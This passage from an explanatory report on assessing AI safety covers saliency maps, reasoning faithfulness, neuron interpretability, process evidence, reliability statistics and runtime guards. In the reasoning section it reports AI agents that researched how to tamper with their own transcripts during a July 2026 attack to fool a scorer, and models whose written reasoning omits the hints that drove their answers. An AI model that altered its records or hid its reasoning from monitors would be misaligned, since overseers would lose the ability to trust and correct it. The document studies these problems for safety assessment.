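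Some people are also entitled to an explanation, however reliable the model is. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions. An applicant may need the reason to correct a mistake in their file, even if the lender's decisions are accurate overall.

### How to make a heat map

Many explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, also called saliency maps, which mark the pixels that seem to have affected the answer. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how much the network's score for an answer would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Attackers use almost the same calculation to find adversarial examples.

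The gradient can miss an important pixel if the score has stopped responding to it. Suppose a network calculates its score for pneumonia from the brightness of two pixels, a and b:

S = min(2a, 1) + 0.5b

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 1.2. Slightly brightening or darkening *a* does not change the score, because 2*a* is well above the cap of 1, so the gradient is nonzero only for *b*. Yet blacking out *a* would reduce the score to 0.2.

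A method called integrated gradients avoids this problem by measuring the gradient at many brightness levels:

1. Choose a baseline image, often completely black. Its score here is 0.
2. Brighten the baseline in small, equal steps until it becomes the real image.
3. Calculate the gradient at each step. For a, it is 2 during the first half of the steps and 0 during the second. For b, it is always 0.5.
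4. Average the gradients over all the steps, which gives 1 for a and 0.5 for b.
5. Multiply each average by the pixel's total change from the baseline. The results are 1 × 1 = 1 for a and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for b.

The two results add up to 1.2, the whole difference between the scores of the real image and the baseline.

### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. The final network could not recognise anything, so a map that explained the original network should have changed completely.

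Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, did not change at all. With integrated gradients, the map's positive and negative values soon stopped correlating with the original ones, but people could still see the photographed bird in the map after the researchers had randomised many layers.

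This happens because the method's fifth step multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the object's shape appears in the result whatever the weights are. On a handwritten digit with a black background and a black baseline, the background always gets a value of exactly zero.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but integrated gradients still produced maps in which the digit was clearly visible. Some methods' maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training.

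Later researchers repeated these checks on other methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that the bird also stayed visible after randomisation with layer-wise relevance propagation, another popular technique, and removed much of it by modifying the technique. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the amount of change depended on the network, so a method that passes on one network still needs checking on others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show how each patch of the image contributes to its output. Its maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights.

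The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats these checks as a necessary condition for an explanation. They are not sufficient, because a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass both. Even a correct heat map shows only where a network responds, not what it does with that part of the picture. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one supporting "transverse flute".

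### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American clinicians in a randomised study published in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients they saw predictions from an ordinary model, and for others from a model with a deliberate bias, such as treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have revealed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

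| Help given | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased model caused a loss of 11 points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of them. The 95% interval for the maps' effect ran from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so chance could explain even that small gain. The maps may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not solve the problem.

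Readable models may not help people catch errors either. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula's predictions. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting its output. However, people who saw the formula were worse at noticing large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with three bathrooms and a single bedroom. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them.

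This counts against Rudin's position but doesn't refute it. The participants were ordinary people making quick estimates, whereas her strongest examples involve engineers with months to study a model or defendants with a personal reason to check it. Explanations may be more useful for finding faults before release than for catching individual errors during a busy shift.

### Written reasoning

Most leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is faithful if it includes the considerations that determined the answer. Researchers can partly test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that states the supposed answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

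In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning usually gave a plausible argument for the answer without mentioning the hint. Both models are now old, and these percentages may not apply to current ones.

More recent evidence concerns how much of their reasoning models leave out of the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, the text has to contain at least some of the real calculation, which offers some protection. As models solve harder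 problems without writing out their reasoning, fewer tasks have this protection.

Models can also tamper with their own transcripts. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents researched ways to do this because they expected a scorer to read the transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out more skillful ones that it had missed.

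Still, incomplete reasoning can contain useful warnings. OpenAI estimated that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. A written plan to break a rule is a good reason to investigate, but finding no such plan is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

### Can people read single neurons?

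Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior in terms of its internal parts. They hypothesize what a part does, then switch that part off or change it and check whether the output changes as predicted. The smallest natural part is a neuron, one of the units in a layer, whose output is a single number called its activation.

For years, many researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to study. One neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. This adds a possible source of error, because an autoencoder may reproduce the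 activity accurately without capturing how the model computes it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence. For instance, the car-and-cat neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on an older model.

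Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Critics doubt how much it changes. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the argument.

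Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be about right, because someone can know what every neuron mainly does without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. But several experiments support the narrower claim that neurons are reasonable parts to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's computations in terms of neurons could be as compact as one in terms of sparse autoencoder features.

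In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responded to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

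*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, studies a newer Qwen model that processes each word with a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

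That accuracy is less impressive for finding rare events. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't, about 98% of the passages the judge flags will be false alarms. The small rise in loss is also an average, so switching off the weak activations might remove a rare but dangerous behaviour without visibly changing that average.

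Larger models may be harder to follow even if each neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), nobody outside the leading companies knows whether interpretability methods work on models with unpublished designs.

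### Circuits and certificates

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. To find one, researchers collect examples of the behaviour and look for the parts that matter most on them. But replacing a few examples with equally good ones can change which parts they find, so the circuit may reflect the chosen examples more than the concept they illustrate.

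Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, adapt randomised smoothing to this problem. They delete examples at random, search for the circuit again, and repeat this many times. A neuron is in the certified circuit if more than a share τ of the searches include it, and out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it. If p is the probability of deleting each example, decisions about certified neurons cannot change under any combination of up to r additions, removals or replacements, where

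r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. At this deletion rate, r could not exceed 6 even if the searches agreed perfectly. With p = 0.99, r could reach 68, but each search would then have an average of one photograph left from a set of 100.

The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images, with up to 41% fewer neurons. This suggests that removing unstable parts also removes some misleading cues. But the guarantee covers only stability, so if every crocodile photograph showed water, a neuron that detects water could be certified. The experiments also used fairly small networks, including GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

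### Is this enough to judge a model safe?

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Their main worry is false confidence. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, one may still exist in the other 70%. They want researchers to report how much of a model they examined, for instance by saying that they found no such circuit among the 10% of connections with the strongest measured effects.

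Careful explanations of much simpler networks have also turned out to be incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, one team explained in 2023 how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both had missed part of the answer. Large models take far more computation to study. One method of tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

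There may also be limits to explaining a model in human terms. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models might use distinctions for which people have no concept. They argue mathematically that an idealised network has more possible internal properties than there are finite descriptions. But a real computer has only finitely many states, so every property has a finite description, though it might be far too long to read. They acknowledge that whether trained models use such distinctions is still an open question.

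Partial understanding can still be useful. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which researchers used a model's internal activity to detect planted deceptive behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now focuses on specific safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now helps investigate why models misbehaved.

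In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did this better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with extra training. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other teams had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. The models scored lower on tests of that knowledge, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden it instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the test scores could have released these models believing the knowledge was gone.

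Other results are less encouraging. Barez and colleagues report that steering a model's internal activity often works less well on inputs unlike those used to develop the method, and that it fails without warning. They also cite a study in which current interpretability tools gave AI auditors no clear advantage over simply questioning the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) therefore recommends validating any internal indicator before using it as a measure of safety.

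Investigators also need access to the model. Henry reports that METR could not run the main model involved in the July attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore could not check the agents' written reasoning against the model's internal activity.

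## What does a careful development process add to test results?

Besides testing a system and studying its internal workings, reviewers can examine how developers specified, built, checked and changed it. Engineers call evidence from this examination process evidence, and evidence about the finished system's behaviour product evidence. Process evidence can show whether a test score measures what it appears to measure. It may also justify some confidence in a system before testing starts, so that fewer tests are needed.

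### Defects at each stage

Every stage of development can introduce a defect that leaves the test score looking good.

| Stage | Possible defect | Why the score can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The model predicts the wrong quantity | The test measures the same quantity |
| Data | Labels are wrong in a consistent way | The test labels contain the same mistake |
| Training | Test cases get into the training data | The model can recall the answers |
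| Verification | The scoring program accepts wrong answers | Wrong answers count as right |
| Deployment | Local equipment produces unusable inputs | The test contained only usable ones |
| Change | An update breaks cases that used to work | It fixes at least as many others |

In ordinary software, someone writes down what the program must do. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, point out that a learned system's requirements are implicit in its training data, so choosing a poor label sets a poor requirement. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program ranked patients by predicted medical costs. Less money was spent on black patients than on equally sick white ones,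 so accurate cost predictions understated how ill black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Scoring programs can also be wrong. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues checked the apparently correct software repairs made by an agent using GPT-4. For 33% of them, the problem description included the solution, and another 31% were suspect because the tests were too weak. Excluding these cases lowered the agent's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%.

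Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the use of an accurate system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often took them in badly lit rooms.

Updates can do harm even when they raise average accuracy. Suppose an update to a car's vision system raises its accuracy from 95% to 96% on 10,000 test images. It may have corrected 300 errors and introduced 200 others. If most of the new errors involve children near the road, the car has become more dangerous. Developers will notice this only if they compare the two versions case by case.

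### Wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. They flagged cases where a trained model confidently disagreed with the given label, then asked people to check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet. These are minimums because the search misses errors the models didn't flag.

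Wrong labels can change which model looks best. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the larger of two related networks still scored better. But the smaller one would have scored better if the share of originally mislabelled pictures had been about six percentage points higher. Larger networks seem better at learning the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

The effect of labelling mistakes on a safety claim depends on whether they are random. Suppose 3.3% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, and a model errs on 1% of cases. Its measured error rate will be about 4.2%, which makes the model look worse than it is. If the same 3.3% of labels were wrong because the labellers made a consistent mistake, such as calling one kind of tumour harmless, a model trained on their labels could copy it. Its measured error rate could then be zero while its true error rate was 3.3%.

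Reviewers can learn something from how the cases were labelled. If two people label each case independently and each is wrong 5% of the time, they will both be wrong on 0.25% of cases. They will disagree on 9.5%, which a third person can settle. But if both follow the same faulty instructions, they will agree on the same wrong answers, so reviewers have to check the instructions as well as the agreement rate.

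### Test data in the training set

Leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use gets into training or testing and makes a model look better than it is. The simplest case is a test example that also appears in the training data. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, had a near-copy in the training set. A model that is right on 75% of new images and on every copied one will score 77.5% on this test set.

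Leakage can be much worse when many records come from one person. A brain scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look alike. If a developer assigns slices to training and test sets at random, the network can recognise a person's brain and give the diagnosis it learned for that person in training. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*. Splitting by slice instead of by person raised accuracy by 29 to 55 percentage points on four datasets. They then gave people random diagnoses, so that there was nothing to learn about disease. The network still scored about 96% when they split the data by slice, but 50% when they split it by person.

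In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars far better than older statistical methods. After they corrected the studies' errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

Language models are harder to check because their training data may include any test published on the web. One solution is to write a new test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same or only slightly lower. Possible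 leakage is therefore a reason to check a score, but it doesn't prove the score is wrong.

### Datasheets, model cards and version records

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues propose describing a dataset in a datasheet, which answers questions about why the data were created, what they contain, who collected and labelled them, how they were cleaned and who maintains them. A reviewer can use the answers to look for particular defects. For example, if a datasheet lists 20,000 scans from 4,000 patients, the reviewer knows to ask whether any patient appears in both the training and test sets.

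A model card is a document that describes a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) ask developers to state the model's intended uses, test data, performance measures and results for different groups. A hospital can compare this information with its own patients and equipment. If the card reports results only for adults, it gives a children's hospital no evidence that the model works for its patients.

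Version records help a reviewer confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. This matters because a retrained copy with the same score may behave differently. The records identify the data, code, settings and random seed behind each model, and often include a hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash, so the reviewer can compare the hash of the model in use with the recorded one.

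The evidence a careful development process provides depends on what developers write down. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face in *What's documented in AI?* and found that developers filled in the sections on training far more often than those on limitations and evaluation. A dishonest developer can also write a convincing card for a model with a backdoor, and a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the file since the hash was recorded. Documents are most useful when a reviewer can check a sample of their claims against the data.

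### From a careful process to a probability

Good records may reveal defects, but a regulator also wants to know how likely the system is to fail. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggest using evidence about the development process to estimate θ, the probability that the system has no faults that would make it violate its safety requirements in its intended use. A system without such faults never has a safety failure in that use, so the probability of completing any number of uses without one is at least θ.

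Suppose that a faulty system would fail on a fraction q of uses. After n tests without a failure, the chance that the next m uses also succeed is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that makes this chance smallest. That value is intermediate, because a large q would almost certainly have exposed the fault in testing, and a tiny one would probably cause no failure in the next m uses.

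For θ = 0.95, 1,000 clean tests and 10,000 further uses, the worst q is about one in 4,100. Suppose equally careful processes produce 1,000 systems, of which 950 are fault-free and 50 are faulty. All 950 fault-free systems and 39 of the faulty ones pass the tests. Of these 989 systems, the 950 and about three of the faulty ones complete the next 10,000 uses without failure, so the chance of success is 953/989, or about 96%.

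The table gives the results for other values of θ. The first row instead shows the 50–50 forecast for n more uses, which follows from assuming that all failure rates were equally likely before testing.

| Prior confidence that the system is fault-free | Chance of n more successes | 10n more | 100n more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
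| 95% | 99% | 96% | 95% |

Nearly all of the 96% comes from the prior confidence, since the chance would be at least 95% without any tests. Testing makes more difference over a short period, reducing the risk of a failure in the next n uses from as much as 5% to at most 1.3%. If only 50% confidence in the process was justified, the chance of 10n more successes is 60%, far below the claimed 96%.

An assumption that looks pessimistic can easily make this calculation too optimistic. Suppose reviewers are 50% confident that a system is fault-free and assume that a faulty one is equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 1. The average faulty system would then fail half the time, and nearly all faulty systems would fail within 1,000 tests. If the system passed all 1,000, the reviewers would be 99.9% confident that the next 10,000 uses would be failure-free, whereas the worst-case calculation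 gives 60%.

A single failure proves that the system was not fault-free, and confidence in it collapses. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this collapse realistic, because operators usually do withdraw critical equipment after a failure that might come from its design.

### Starting with a small fleet

An aircraft type may make a billion flights, but *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) estimates that it makes only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The paper suggests an approach called bootstrapping, in which regulators first ask for confidence in a short period of operation with few aircraft, then use the experience from that period to justify the next.

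In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, 10,000 hours of testing support the first 100,000 hours of service. If nothing goes wrong in that time, the combined hours support about a million more. Total operation grows elevenfold at each stage, so it would pass a billion hours after five stages of service.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how quickly a fleet of automated vehicles can grow. With a prior confidence of 92%, an operator can be 95% confident of avoiding accidents for about five times as much driving as the fleet has already done. Suppose five vehicles have driven without an accident for two years, or 120 vehicle-months. The operator can then be 95% confident of avoiding accidents for another 600 vehicle-months, which would take the same five vehicles ten years to drive. If the operator starts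 adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will drive the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the fleet will take about 17 months.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects to this approach. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that it exposes road users to undue risk, whether developers rely only on accumulated miles or argue that the system is "probably perfect". In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that testing without a safety driver is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when there is justified confidence beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with his criticism of "probably perfect" arguments in the talk.

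They agree with him that early users face a greater estimated risk. With θ = 0.95, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next hour is about 0.019/n after n hours without a failure. That is about two in a million after 10,000 hours and two in 100 million after a million hours. It reaches the aviation target of one in a billion only after about 19 million hours. If the system has a serious fault, early users are the most likely to discover it by being harmed.

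Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage and later experience lowers the estimated risk further. That is a reasonable answer for people who know the risk and choose to take part, but it is less convincing for pedestrians, who share the road with the new car and never agreed to help test it. Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe, instead of on vehicle testing.

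### Can a neural network be fault-free?

A car's image classifier that misreads one image in a hundred is not fault-free in the ordinary sense. Strigini and Povyakalo use a narrower definition of failure, under which a misread image would not count if the rest of the car always prevented it from causing harm. But θ then describes the whole car, and reviewers need good reasons to believe that no dangerous error will ever cause harm.

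Bishop and colleagues think it may be plausible to be confident that a vehicle will never fail if it does a simple job in a mine or factory and a simple, separately verified safety system can stop it. They don't expect much confidence that a self-driving car in ordinary traffic will never fail, because its surroundings are too complicated and it relies heavily on machine learning.

A weaker starting point is that the failure rate is probably below some small bound ε. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use this to calculate confidence that the rate meets a less strict requirement p. After n miles without a failure, the lowest confidence consistent with the prior is

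θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is now the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least this safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. If reviewers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than that, Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles are enough. By the same formula, a prior confidence of 50% would require about 273 million miles, so it would save almost nothing.

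The bound must also be low enough for the number of future uses. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that a system fails on at most one use in a million, and it passes 1,000 tests. Its worst-case chance of completing the next 10,000 uses without failure is about 95%. If the bound is one in 10,000 instead, the chance falls to about 35%, because a system at the bound would probably fail at least once.

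Failure-free operation, however long, cannot lower this forecast below the bound. With a bound of one in a thousand, the worst-case calculation would still allow that failure rate after a billion successful uses, a result Bishop and colleagues call neither useful nor credible. Developers would need other evidence to justify a lower bound as the fleet grows.

The weaker prior lets the mathematics apply to neural networks, but a reviewer still has to explain why a network is 90% likely to be 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems that turned out to be safe after similar checks, then adjusting for simulations and doubts about the data. For a new kind of driving network, there may be few similar systems with long enough records.

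### Does a careful process lower failure rates?

Regulators often act as if a careful development process adds to the evidence from testing. For design faults, Western civil aviation authorities ask developers to show that they followed good practice, without requiring a calculated failure probability. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence that a system was produced well and for independent checks, including statistical testing.

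Strigini and Povyakalo say there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions keeps the failure rate below a given limit. Even if the precautions reduce the number of faults, the remaining faults may differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Careful, expensive projects have also produced systems with serious faults. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

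Measuring the effect of a development process is difficult for critical software. Rushby and colleagues explain that if development has gone well, the final checks should find no faults and the system should not fail in service, so researchers can't judge a standard by counting the faults or failures it prevents. Rushby and colleagues instead propose experiments that would ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of the faults those requirements address, or would count how many such systems have run without failing. The certifiers' estimates may be unreliable. Experts judge probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but a software assessor sees few products and may never learn their true failure rates.

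Commercial aviation's safety record is the best evidence that a demanding process can work. By 2014, the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. But this record also reflects trained pilots, backup equipment and decades of accident investigation, so we can't tell from it how much the software process contributed. The record also comes from software that engineers could inspect line by line. Careful labelling and version control remove known causes of error from a neural network, but nobody has shown that they justify a θ of 0.95.

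Process evidence therefore seems much more useful for giving reasons to doubt or believe a test result than for deriving a precise probability. If reviewers find that the same patients appear in both the training and test sets, they should reject the score, and they don't need a statistical theory of development to do so. If they find no such defect, they have some reason for confidence, but how much is a matter of judgement. They should report how the final claim changes with θ.

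### How closely must past operation match future use?

Even a justified prior is of little use if the system's later use differs from its recorded operation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much old evidence counts after driving conditions change. In its example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, and the share of situations that are hazardous falls from 14% to 9%. Reviewers are 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter, and 80% confident for each season that it fails in at most one situation in 10,000.

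They calculate that 1,000 clean winter situations provide about as much evidence of summer safety as 120 clean summer ones. With 200 summer situations already completed, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the summer failure rate is at most one in a thousand. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't settle whether summer is as safe as winter.

These figures appear too high. The paper omits its proof, and the stated assumptions allow the following prior:

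| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Every situation | 1 in 10,000 |

With this prior, the final confidence is about 86% instead of 90%, so 90% can't be the worst case. The benefit of additional winter driving still levels off, but reviewers should not rely on the exact exchange rate.

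Tests can also provide less evidence when their outcomes depend on one another. A car that drives for hours in good weather may succeed every time because the conditions stay easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that if reviewers have too little confidence beforehand, tests without failures can eventually make them less confident that the system is reliable. This happens because a very long run of successes becomes better evidence of easy conditions than of a low failure rate.

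Records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. A safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger, but a log may not record which. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how much failure-free operation would restore confidence in such a monitor after one failure, assuming that it always has some chance of error. In one case, the answer was about 10 trillion further correct decisions when the analysis distinguished the two types of failure, and about a thousand times fewer when it didn't. These numbers are far beyond practical testing, but the gap between them shows that even a worst-case method can be too optimistic if the records leave out something important.

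*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, extends the worst-case forecast to systems that have already failed a few times. It also warns that a forecast is conservative only relative to a particular claim, model and set of observations. For instance, the value of q that gives the most cautious forecast for the next 10,000 uses will generally not do so for the next million. Reviewers therefore have to repeat the calculation whenever the claim changes.

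## What do monitors, backup systems and human supervisors add?

A system can be safe however badly its neural network performs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a network steering a drone that is harmless as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can track the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if the drone reaches the edge.

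Sound components can also combine into an unsafe system. Suppose a car's main driving software correctly recognises a cardboard box on the road and decides to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard, and another car hits it from behind. Both systems worked as intended. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure rather than a component failure, and list the Boeing 737 crashes linked to the MCAS flight control software among real cases.

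### Guarding a component or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two positions on making systems with learned components safe. From the dependability perspective, developers should trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly. From the trustworthiness perspective, they should justify confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and analysis.

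The main argument for guarding is that nobody can yet show that a large network fails rarely enough for the most dangerous uses. A guard avoids this problem when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a short program can check that a railway timetable never puts two trains on the same track at the same time, whether a person or a network wrote it. Running such checks while a system operates is called runtime verification.

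Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go further and urge developers to stop trying to align AI models and concentrate on using them safely. That seems too strong for general-purpose language models. A guard needs a precise definition of unacceptable output, and they concede that correctness is hard to specify for tasks such as research and correspondence. External guards also work best when the guarded component does not work against them, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. Developers of such systems need evidence about the model as well as guards around it. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both positions and expect most real systems to fall between them.

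### How a guard works

Consider an emergency-braking guard on a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The car's planner proposes a new path ten times a second, and the guard checks each one:

1. It measures the distance to the nearest object on the path by radar.
2. It subtracts the two metres that the car will travel before the next check.
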